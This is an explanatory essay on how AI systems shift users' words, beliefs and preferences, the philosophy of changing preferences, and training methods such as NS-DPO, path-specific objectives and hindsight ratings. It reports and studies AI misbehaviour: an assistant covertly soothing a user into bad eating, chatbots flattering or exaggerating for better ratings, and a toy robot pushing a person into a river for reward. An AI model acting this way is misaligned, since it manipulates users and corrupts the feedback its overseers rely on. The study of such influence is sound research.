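Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", unusually often, and these words soon became more common in scientific writing. The simplest explanation is that scientists were pasting in text from ChatGPT. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words such as "significant" had become more frequent in both abstracts and talks at machine-learning conferences. But speakers can read from notes that a chatbot wrote, so later studies examined unscripted conversation.

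Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, taking equal numbers from each podcast. The use of 20 words that researchers associate with AI rose by about 23% on average, although "crucial" and "realm" became less common. The use of synonyms barely changed. The 20 words had already become more common in writing since ChatGPT's release, and if an unrelated fashion had caused that, their use in speech would probably have risen too. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI or ordinary language change was responsible.

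Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, have a better answer to the fashion explanation. Their latest data cover 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, all classified by software as spontaneous conversation. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, a combination of words that ChatGPT doesn't favor and whose use had followed a similar course before its release. On science and technology podcasts, people said "delve" about 44% more often than estimated in the period 13 to 18 months after the release.

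The researchers then repeated the analysis for the words ChatGPT favors most, substituting various earlier dates for its release date. They found no comparable rise, so the trend wasn't already under way. A fashion could still have begun in the same months by coincidence, but it would have had to involve the same words that ChatGPT favors.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that, for example, always said "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

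The rise of "delve" did not last. In the most recent months, its use on science and technology podcasts was 15% below the estimate, although "boast" and "meticulous" stayed above theirs. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began avoiding the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also use it less. So an influence on a whole population can reverse, perhaps more easily when people have noticed it. Word choice is also a very small preference, and nobody has traced a political or moral value from a chatbot into public life in this way.

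### When influenced answers become training data

AI systems learn from people whom earlier AI systems have influenced. A chatbot may affect what people write and which answers they like. Developers then use the writing that people publish for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the ratings that people give to answers for RLHF. The resulting model influences people in turn.

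There is evidence for parts of this loop. The podcast study suggests that a model's habits can pass into human speech, and Meta's test shows that users' reactions can shape the next model. Models that train on their own output tend to lose variety. Yakura and colleagues warn that fresh human language, which some researchers had expected to limit this loss, will be less useful for doing so if it already carries the models' habits.

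*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models how the loop could harden beliefs. In the model, a group of people tell an AI their estimates of some fact, and the AI combines these and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier opinion. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI.

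If a is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and b is the weight each person gives to the AI's, the group becomes certain of a wrong answer whenever

n × a × b > 1

Below that threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross it. Here a population's beliefs lock in, whereas the earlier formal models locked in one user's initial preferences. The result doesn't carry over directly to preferences, because they may have no true value. The model also leaves out people talking to each other. Qiu and colleagues add that people may give less weight to an opinion pooled from a larger group, so a large population won't necessarily cross the threshold.

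They looked for the loop in 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected through a site that gave people access to ChatGPT. If the loop narrows people's thinking, the ideas in their messages should become less varied, and variety should fall faster when a new version trained on more recent human data arrives. The researchers sorted 5.4 million concepts into a tree of clusters, from specific to general, and focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

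The main measure of variety takes pairs of concepts from people's messages and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest shared cluster for every pair contained a thousand concepts.

Messages to GPT-4 became less varied over time, but messages to GPT-3.5 became more varied. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downward after each of three version changes. For the last change, only one of five alternative measures showed a significant downturn, and one moved in the opposite direction.

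A gradual change in the users or their tasks shouldn't produce a sudden change on the day the site switches versions. Qiu and colleagues also checked whether new users explained the result by following the most active 1% of users and adjusting for date, language and other differences. Variety declined after version changes on all six measures, but the decline was significant on only two, and neither was the main measure.

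Even a clear downturn would not show that the loop exists. People may write differently to a new version for other reasons, such as its handling some tasks better or asking fewer questions. They might also send a chatbot a narrower range of messages without their beliefs becoming less varied. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early and say they aren't yet certain why the drops occur.

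### What developers' own data could show

An AI company could run the experiment that Chen, Zheng and Zhu proposed to explain the rising standards of Chatbot Arena's voters. It knows which version of a model each account used and how the user rated its answers, and it assigns versions at random in its user tests. The company could keep a random group of consenting users on an older model for several months while others use the new one, then compare how the two groups rate the same saved answers.

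The company could also use the ratings to test whether a preference that one AI system induced would enter the training of the next. It would train a separate reward model on each group's ratings and check whether the two models rank answers differently.

Researchers outside the companies would find it hard to do this with ordinary reactions, because these are rare. Even with a million prompts per group in Meta's test, the plausible range for the 9.7% increase in hearts ran from under 1% to almost 19%. Asking people to rate saved answers would require a much smaller sample. Qiu and colleagues also suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, which would let outsiders run randomized experiments on products people already use.

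Old records may be harder to get. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend in rated conversations. Users may be the best source for a history that goes back to 2022, since they can download their conversations, as the 52 donors did.

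## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

If a company ran that experiment and found that its assistant had made users like praise more, it would still have to decide whether the new preference deserves as much respect as any other. Philosophers and economists studied this question long before chatbots existed. Their examples are mostly people who marry, change careers or lose their ideals.

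### What the person wants now

One answer is that a person's present preferences should take priority. Parfit (1984) defends this view in *Reasons and Persons* for preferences that rest on ideals, meaning judgments about what is worth wanting. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If he gave both sets of values equal weight, he might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit considers this irrational, because the young man would be giving values he now thinks worthless the same weight as values he thinks justified.

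People learn as they get older, so perhaps the young man should defer to his older self. Parfit replies that anyone who believes a particular later view will be better justified has, in effect, already adopted it. Judgment can also get worse, and Parfit notes that many poets make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*.

He has more trouble with the suggestion that it is arrogant to trust one's present values over one's later ones. But if that argument works, the young man would also have no reason to trust his own values over those of equally sensible strangers, and would have to give theirs equal weight.

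Present preferences also differ from momentary urges. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed, and that terror is interfering with how they usually guide his actions, as a box of chocolates can for someone who cares about her health. Brenda, another atheist, converts after returning day after day to Michelangelo's *Pietà*. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she too calls for a priest. Pettigrew thinks Brenda's values really have changed and that she may act on them. The distinction is sensible but hard for an observer to apply, since Bill and Brenda make the same request.

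A person's present preferences should count for much less when they are simple tastes. In an example of Pettigrew's, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't then, so he should turn it down. He wants enjoyment at both ages, and only what he enjoys will change. Some economists explain most apparent changes of taste in this way. Pettigrew accepts the explanation for Erik but not for deeper values. If a person only ever wanted to get whatever she preferred at the time, she should be glad to swap her values for any that were easier to satisfy, and it isn't clear in what sense she would have valued anything.

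The harder problem for this position is that every preference is present at some time. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind, and asks her to regard him then as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does change his mind and asks her to consent.

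Most people think that someone of sound mind who has received a promise can release the other person from it. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold may not meet this condition, because addiction clouds his judgment. The Russian is of sound mind, yet Parfit thinks his wife might reasonably feel that she can't accept his release, because she made her promise to the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists.

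Not every past desire counts in this way. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later stopped wanting to. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered less. He finds it hard to believe that his old desire gives him a strong reason to write poems now. (Derek, the reluctant poet in the formal models, is based on this example.)

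### Letting each self judge its own life

Sometimes a person's choice determines what she will prefer. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who can teach at Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life she picks. He also imagines someone who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she stays single. Trying to satisfy the preferences they will actually have doesn't help either of them choose, because those preferences depend on the choice.

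Bykvist proposes judging each life by how much the person would favor it while leading it, ignoring what she would think of it while leading another. Suppose that if she led life 1, she would score life 1 at 0 and life 2 at −2, and if she led life 2, she would score life 1 at 8 and life 2 at 6. She would prefer life 1 in both cases. Bykvist still says life 2 is better for her, because she would like it while living it but would be indifferent to life 1 while living that.

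This overrides a preference she would have whatever she did, and in life 2 she may regret not having the alternative. Bykvist answers that any regret has already lowered her score for life 2, so counting it again would be a mistake. Critics can also ask how anyone could compare the strength of one possible self's feelings with another's. He replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

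Taken alone, Bykvist's rule would justify almost any influence that made people like their lives more. He avoids this by assuming that the preferences are already rational, autonomous and authentic. His account therefore needs another test to determine which preferences are autonomous, which is the main thing a developer would want to know. He also sets aside conflicts between a person's preferences at different times within one life.

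### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew gives weight to the present self's values as well. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values, as one might treat a company or a committee. When he chooses, he scores each option from the viewpoint of each self, multiplies each score by that self's weight, and adds up the results.

His main example is Aneri, who has offers to become a conservation officer or a police officer. She expects police work to make her value conformity more, and she would then like the job. Suppose, with simpler numbers than Pettigrew's, that her present self scores staying as she is, in conservation, at 6 and changing, by joining the police, at 2. Her later self would score staying at 5 if she stayed, and changing at 9 if she changed. If the later self has weight w and the present self has the rest, the totals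 are:

staying: (1 − w) × 6 + w × 5 = 6 − w

changing: (1 − w) × 2 + w × 9 = 2 + 7w

These are equal when w = 0.5. If Aneri gives her later self more than half the weight, she should join the police.

This method is attractive because it respects both what Aneri values now and her conflicting wish not to be trapped by those values for life. It can also include past selves. Pettigrew's Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with friends, and then suddenly came to care only about physics. Her university offer depends partly on the studying she did to support a life in music. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give her earlier self's wishes some weight, just as a woman deciding about university may consider the wishes of a dead grandmother who made sacrifices for her education.

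But someone who can influence the later self can exploit the sum. Suppose Aneri gives her later self a weight of only 0.1. Staying then totals 5.9. If the police academy can make its recruits love the job so much that they score it X, changing totals 1.8 + 0.1X, which is higher whenever X is above 41. In general, changing wins if

X > 1 + 4 / w

so cutting the weight to 0.01 only raises the threshold to 401. As long as the later self has any weight at all, a strong enough influence wins. The real-time reward objective has the same weakness.

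Aneri could prevent this by limiting how high a score can go. With a maximum of 10 and a weight of 0.1, changing could never total more than 2.8. One version of this idea, the zero-one rule, gives everyone's worst outcome a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. Pettigrew rejects it because of people like Michael, who keeps imagining worse and worse horrors. Each new horror becomes his new 0 and raises the scores of the outcomes above it, including a lemon ice cream, even though he enjoys the ice cream no more than before. A maximum still helps protect against manipulation, but the scores would no longer measure how strongly each self wants something.

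Pettigrew also allows the weights to differ from one possible future to another, so Aneri could give no weight to a later self that resulted from manipulation. But as with Bykvist, she would first need a separate way to tell manipulation from ordinary change.

The total can also depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone deciding whether to adopt a girl gives adopting a total of 2 and not adopting a total of 1. When this person considers separately the futures in which she is an introvert and those in which she is an extrovert, the total for adopting falls to 0. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about, which is hard to do without yet knowing what those selves will be like.

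### When a policy changes tastes

Governments face this problem when a policy changes a whole population's preferences. Suppose a city asks its residents what a network of cycle lanes would be worth to them, and their answers add up to less than the cost. It builds the lanes anyway, people take up cycling, and five years later they value the network at more than it cost. Whether the project was worth the money depends on whether the city counts residents' earlier or later preferences.

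In 1971, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker began modeling tastes that depend on past consumption. He later found a condition under which economists can still compare some situations. Roughly, anyone who would welcome a move from one situation to another must still prefer the new situation after getting used to it. A series of welcome moves then never leads back to its starting point, so economists can count the series as an improvement.

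Bykvist's marriage case violates this condition, because the single woman would welcome marriage and the married woman would welcome a divorce. His career case satisfies it but gets no verdict, because the philosopher and the fiddler would each refuse to switch. The cycle lanes get no verdict either, because the residents didn't want them beforehand and wouldn't give them up now. The city might get a verdict if it built the network in small stages and the residents welcomed each one. But someone who wanted to change people's tastes for his own benefit could also proceed in small stages.

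In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), the economist Douglas Bernheim and his coauthors suggest that people partly choose the worldview by which they judge their experiences. In their model, a person evaluates the future by both her current worldview and the one she expects to have, with weights set by a trait they call mindset flexibility. This trait resembles w in Aneri's sum, but it describes how people do choose, while Pettigrew's weights are part of a theory of how they should. The simulated users in the 2022 experiment on penalizing preference shifts followed a version of Bernheim's theory. The theory can help a government predict how residents will come to feel about cycle lanes, but the government still has to decide which of their feelings to use when it measures the benefit.

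### Sour grapes

In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the sour grapes to ask where preferences come from. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If satisfying preferences is all that matters, keeping the grapes from him does no harm, since he no longer wants them. Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them out of reach. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. They worry most about people who ask for little because poverty or oppression has taught them to expect little.

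Adapting to circumstances isn't always a fault. A Stoic or a Buddhist may set out to want less, and may end up as content without grapes as Aesop's fox. Elster called this deliberate change character planning and thought it compatible with autonomy. The fox, by contrast, changes without noticing, and he wouldn't recognize the true explanation.

Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many of the adaptive preferences other philosophers dismiss are rational and worth pursuing. Suppose a knee injury ends a dancer's career and she comes to love teaching dance. She might never have wanted to teach if she could still perform, but it would be odd to say that her love of teaching doesn't count. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of them.

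A defender of Elster can reply that the dancer knows how she came to teaching, while the fox is fooling himself. But disqualifying every preference with a hidden cause would rule out most tastes. Hardly anyone can say why they like the food or music they do, and much of the explanation is what was available when they were young. A preference's origin therefore seems to matter mainly as a warning. When a preference suits whoever shaped it, or suits the person's circumstances a little too well, there is good reason to examine it further before relying on it.

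### Approving of one's own preferences

Bruckner's test relies on people's preferences about their own preferences. In an example from Pettigrew, Giang values seriousness and considers joking a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does. He has a good reason to spend time with Gail if it would change him in this way. The test's main advantage is that the person supplies the standard, so nobody else has to decide which of their preferences are really theirs.

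Pettigrew thinks the approach works for Giang but not in general. Preferences about preferences often change along with the preferences they are about. A woman without children may be glad that she doesn't want any, and after having a child she may be just as glad that she wants one. To choose between these two higher-level preferences, she would need a third level, which might change as well. It also isn't obvious why the higher level should take priority when the levels conflict. Someone who loves television talent shows but wishes he loved Handel could resolve the conflict by learning to love Handel or by giving up his snobbery about television.

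The problem is more direct when someone else does the influencing, because they can change a person's approval along with the preference. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses an objection that Sunstein later raised with the philosopher L. A. Paul. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, she may approve of the nudge afterward only because the experience changed her.

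ParetoUD's version of Pettigrew's test also requires her approval beforehand, which deals with this when the change is sudden. A gradual change can still pass. Suppose something shifts a woman's values slightly every month, and she would approve of each shift both before and after it. All twelve shifts pass the test, although in January she might have been appalled by the values she holds in December. Comparing January directly with December would catch this, but it would also block a slow education that she could not have appreciated at the start.

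### Choices that nobody can judge beforehand

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul argues that people cannot properly evaluate some changes in advance. Her best-known example is having a first child, which teaches people what being a parent is like and changes what they care about.

Standard decision theory, as set out in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), gives each act a value:

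V(A) = Σ p(S) × U(A and S)

Here p(S) is how likely the person thinks it is that the world is in state S, U(A and S) is how good act A would be for her in that state, and the sum runs over all the states. If one act has the highest value, choosing an act with a lower value is irrational. Paul objects that a woman without children can't assign values to U for being a parent, because she doesn't know what it would be like for her.

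One reply is that she can estimate her future score from other parents' scores. If 80% of parents like her score parenthood at 9 and the rest score it at 1, she can expect 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. Paul answers that someone who chooses a life by consulting statistics about strangers is not choosing authentically. Paul suggests that the person instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. The statistics seem more useful than Paul's question to someone who wants her life to go well, though they are a poor guide to her own score if her circumstances are unusual.

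Paul's argument also applies less widely than it may seem. Nobody has to try heroin to have good reason to avoid addiction. A person can often judge how a change would affect her health, money or family even if she can't imagine how it would feel. So a company that wants to change its customers can't dismiss all their objections by saying they won't know until they try.

The philosopher Agnes Callard doubts that people usually acquire new values in a single leap. She describes a process called aspiration, in which people work toward a value they can't yet fully appreciate. For example, a student in a music class may find the symphonies dull but suspect that they contain something worth hearing. Callard calls the student's reasons for continuing proleptic, meaning that they rest on an incomplete, anticipatory sense of some good. The student's current values don't fully justify the effort,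 and she doesn't yet have the values that would. On this view she is still acting for reasons, and acquiring a value can be rational throughout.

An aspirant may be wrong about the value they expect to find. A recruit to a cult may also sense something valuable in it and work hard to appreciate it. Callard's account explains how a change of values can be reasonable, but to judge the recruit's change, an outside observer would still need to know whether the recruit can ask awkward questions, meet old friends and leave.

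### Judging how the change happened

These practical questions are central to *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts by the researcher Nora Ammann. It applies the philosophical debate to AI, and its main claim is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it often describes how a government came to power and how it makes decisions. In this sense, a change can be legitimate even if the resulting values are bad.

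Three of Ammann's examples end in a love of jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening and going to concerts, free to stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley, who had no view on jazz, watches one recommended video after another until it becomes an obsession. All three end up with the same taste, so any difference between the cases has to come from how they acquired it. Ammann suggests looking at how far each person directed the change and how easily they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel's change is legitimate by this standard and Elsa's is not. Finley's is in between, because nobody coerced him, but he didn't seek the change, and the interest of the company recommending the videos in keeping him watching may have made it harder to stop.

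The great strength of this approach is that it doesn't require anyone to rank the old values against the new ones, or to put two selves' feelings on a common scale. It also rules out the academy that makes its recruits love police work if they couldn't have resisted the change, however highly they rate the job afterward.

Some good changes can't be stopped halfway. One reader compared them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it would be dangerous to turn back. If a person would endorse such a change both now and later, it isn't clear why being unable to stop midway should count against it. Ammann accepts that her standard will rule out some changes that people would have welcomed, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button, but she thinks giving up the standard would risk much worse. A person could also meet the standard by freely agreeing in advance to a process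 that she can't stop, which seems a better answer for cases like surgery or a strict course of rehabilitation.

Children are a harder case because they don't choose their upbringing and mostly can't stop it, yet parents shape their values more than almost anyone else. Ammann calls her account provisional and plans to test it on parenting and education. Unlike the other positions, it already offers developers a standard they could partly check while a change is still going on.

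### Alice and the soothing assistant

These positions give different answers in the second version of Alice's story, in which her assistant soothed her worries until she was content to eat badly. There are two decisions to judge, whether the assistant should have changed her and how it should now respond to her request for fast food.

| Position | Should the assistant have soothed her worries? | Should it order the food now? |
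|---|---|---|
| Present preferences govern | No. The Alice of that time would have objected | Yes, if this is what she really wants and not a passing urge |
| Each self judges its own life (Bykvist) | Yes, if she likes her new life more than she would have liked the old one and her new preferences are autonomous | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Weighted sum (Pettigrew) | Depends on the weights and on how content she became | Depends on the weight of her earlier self |
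| Origin matters (Elster) | No. The change happened behind her back | Her new preference is weak support for it |
| Approval before and after | No. She would not have approved beforehand | No direct answer |
| Legitimate process (Ammann) | No, if she could neither notice the change nor stop it | No direct answer |

Paul's argument doesn't help the assistant much, because Alice already knew what fast food was like and could judge the risk to her health. Callard's would help only if Alice had been trying to worry less about food, and in the story she hadn't.

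The soothing is wrong under most of the positions, and the two that might allow it can do so only by counting the contentment it produced. The positions differ far more on the food. Carroll and colleagues suspect, partly because of Parfit's work, that there is no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change, though they point out that people help each other acceptably without one.

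Parfit's Russian suggests one argument for refusing, since the earlier Alice, like him, asked for a refusal in advance. But the Russian told his wife that his ideals were essential to who he was, and Alice may have been asking only for help with her diet. The argument from origin has an awkward result here as well. If the assistant refuses because her preference has a bad history, Alice loses control over her own dinner because of something the assistant did to her.

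## Proposals for how AI systems should treat preferences they may change

A developer has to decide what to train Alice's assistant to do, even if philosophers never agree about her case. Researchers have proposed following people's preferences as they change, removing the system's reward for changing people, asking people for their opinion later, limiting how much a system may change them, and no longer using preferences as the target. All of these proposals face the same gap in the data. A record of Alice's choices can show that she started ordering fast food, but not that her assistant had soothed her worries.

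Delayed feedback is the only proposal that researchers have tested on people so far, in an experiment with 200 participants and a field study with eight. Support for the other proposals comes from simulations, invented users and argument.

### Giving recent choices more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, so that old comparisons count for less. They add a date to each entry in the preference dataset. As in ordinary DPO, each answer has an implicit score:

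score = τ × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability that the original model gave it, and τ is a constant. If h is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, and σ is the logistic function, ordinary DPO gives each comparison a penalty of −log σ(h). The new version, NS-DPO (for "non-stationary"), multiplies that penalty by a weight that shrinks with age:

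total penalty = Σ −γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

T is the present step, t is the step at which the person made the choice, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The newest choices, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1. If each step is a month and γ is 0.95, a choice made 20 months before the newest ones has a weight of 0.95^20, or about 0.36.

The right discount for older choices depends on how fast people's preferences change. If a person picks answer A nine times out of ten in January and answer B nine times out of ten in June, ordinary fitting scores the two answers equally. A monthly discount of 0.95 leaves the January choices with 77% of their weight, and B leads by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.2 if the developer used the June choices alone. A discount of 0.5 puts B ahead by 2.0 points, but it also gives almost no weight to any choice more than a few months old.

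For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues derive a suitable value:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

B is the most that preferences could have moved in total, and d is the number of features the model uses to judge an answer. The more preferences drift, the smaller γ should be, so that older choices lose weight faster. Using the formula requires knowing B, which in practice the developer would have to guess. Because of drift, halving the guaranteed error with B fixed takes about sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for methods that assume stable preferences.

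The experiments used a small Llama 2 model and simulated drift over 100 steps. In one, the answers to survey questions about global issues changed gradually from those typical of Americans to those typical of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of the final test pairs correctly, and ordinary DPO about 55%. In another, the labels came from one reward model up to a certain step and from a different one after that. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, the gap between the methods reached about 20 points. The two methods did equally well when preferences didn't drift. Adding the date to the prompt, a simpler solution, made little difference.

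Son and colleagues show that NS-DPO can find a new preference that has permanently replaced an old one. But people often return to their old position, as they did in the panels on immigration. For them, an average over several years would be a better guide than their latest answer. Giving older data less weight may also waste good data, since Chatbot Arena users' choices between answers showed no trend over seven months.

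A more serious problem is that NS-DPO also adapts to preference changes the system caused. If a user came to dislike blunt criticism after months of praise, the discount would give less and less weight to her January choices, which could have revealed the change. Ordinary DPO would at least still count them.

Some researchers measure how well AI agents keep up with users' changing preferences. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 56 invented users who have more than 2,000 preferences between them, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. An agent handles a series of tasks for each user, including food deliveries and travel bookings. Preferences may appear, disappear or change between tasks, and the agent has to work this out from old conversations and from records of browsing and orders, some of which are irrelevant or misleading.

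DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running without extended reasoning and with access to the full history, completed 46% of the tasks on average and succeeded at 27% of them on all four attempts. When it had to rely on its own notes about the user, it averaged 43%. Some weaker models did better with notes than with the full history. These scores depend on choosing the right tools and asking the right questions, so they don't show how often an agent failed because it missed a change.

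The researchers scripted every change in users' preferences in advance, so the agent's actions can't cause any. An agent that would teach real users to like praise could therefore still get a perfect score.

### Removing the reward for influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) prefer giving a system no incentive to change a user's preferences over rewarding it for producing the right ones, because it is hard to decide what a user ought to prefer. They call something "delicate" if designers can't easily say what it should be like and a system can easily manipulate it, and their main example is preferences.

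The method uses a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. A simple one for a recommender looks like this:

```
                   ┌──→ what the user sees ─────┐
recommendation ────┤                            ├──→ click
                   └──→ what the user prefers ──┘
```

A recommendation can lead to clicks by showing the user something she already likes or by changing what she likes. Ordinary training rewards clicks from both routes, while a path-specific objective rewards only those from the first. For each possible action, the developer calculates the reward the system would get if the user's preferences developed as they would have under some default action and the action had its usual effects on everything else.

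Suppose an assistant comments on two essays by the same woman. At first she would rate criticism 6 and praise 5, but if the assistant praises her first essay, she will rate praise 9 and criticism 3 the next time. Praising both essays then earns 5 + 9 = 14, and criticizing both earns 12, so ordinary training favors praise. If the default is criticism, the path-specific calculation keeps her ratings at 6 and 5 throughout. Praising both essays now earns 10, and the assistant does better to criticize. (The numbers are made up.)

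Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. A developer can simulate how preferences would develop under a trusted policy, use a rule of thumb for how they usually develop, or freeze them as they are now. Simulating a trusted policy resembles Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts reward, and freezing resembles their initial reward. Unlike the penalty on induced preference shifts, none of the three penalizes change.

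The paper's simplest example concerns a person's position rather than their preferences. A robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river to earn the 10 points. A system trained with the person's position held fixed gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path.

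Farquhar and colleagues mostly welcome this flexibility, because it lets a system respond to changes it didn't seek. But the robot also responds this way after pushing someone in by accident. An assistant built this way wouldn't praise the woman's essays to make her like praise. If she came to like it anyway, even through something the assistant did, the assistant could then serve the new taste.

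They also tried the method in the toy news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had used. All three defaults slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy. Interests still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the system recommended topics at random, because the simulation made people more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, so it causes drift even if it gets no reward for doing so.

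For this reason, the method makes a system safe only if the system's side effects on people are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may meet this condition, since most people can think critically when others try to influence them. The later experiment on covert political argument found a very small effect, which fits that suggestion. Companionship may be different. In the month-long trial, researchers made a chatbot act warmly without rewarding it for changing anyone, and its users still became more interested in AI companions.

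A deeper difficulty is that the calculation depends on how the woman would rate praise for her second essay if the assistant had praised the first but her preferences had developed as if it hadn't. No experiment can observe that combination. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, a developer has to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions. A path-specific objective therefore requires a model that predicts how a user will change, even though it doesn't require an explanation of why she changed in the past. The developer would probably have to build that model from the same unexplained choices.

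Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. In the recommender, the researchers protected users' interests but let the system build their loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to earn loyalty through good service. But wanting to come back is also a preference, and companies have more reason to cultivate it than any other.

### Asking people later

People who rate advice as soon as they get it are partly rating how well they expect it to work, and a chatbot can inflate that expectation. To prevent this, *RLHS* shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. In its main setting, a simulated shopper questions a chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one. A model then checks whether the product met the shopper's requirements, without relying on the chatbot's claims. The evaluator rates the conversation knowing the result, so exaggerating does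 little to raise the chatbot's rating.

The human experiment compared a chatbot trained this way with one trained on immediate ratings. Each of the 200 participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
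|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a preference dataset collected at that point would have shown little difference between a misleading chatbot and a mostly honest one. This is strong evidence for waiting to collect ratings when later facts can prove the advice wrong. But the researchers told participants what to want, so the experiment can't show what happens when an assistant has changed what someone looks for in a television.

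People also revise their judgments for other reasons outside a laboratory. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends. If they later receive an email on a similar subject, such as a hotel confirmation after a conversation about travel, the extension shows them the old conversation and asks whether they would still rate it the same way. Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart.

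Trust changed in 40 of the 71 cases and fell in 32 of those. The average drop was 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Of the five qualities tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change, and only just (p = 0.045). That isn't much evidence from five tests on eight people's data. Many of the changed ratings may also be ordinary inconsistency, since people in the earlier retest reversed about a third of their choices after three days. However, inconsistency alone should have raised trust about as often as it lowered it.

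The interviews are more useful than the averages because participants gave reasons. One had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it no longer applied. Another tried a recipe and found parts of it confusing. A third read several papers after a conversation about a school project and decided that the chatbot had been more accurate than he first thought. A developer could reasonably give later ratings like these more weight because the participants had learned something.

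The participant with the recipe gave a different kind of reason. She said that repeated survey questions had made her more aware of how readily chatbots agree with people, and more critical as a result. The study had therefore changed the standard by which she judged chatbots, much as panel surveys can change the opinions they measure. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias. Even so, briefly asking people why they changed a rating would add information that no record of choices contains. This would work less well for gradual influence that they hadn't noticed.

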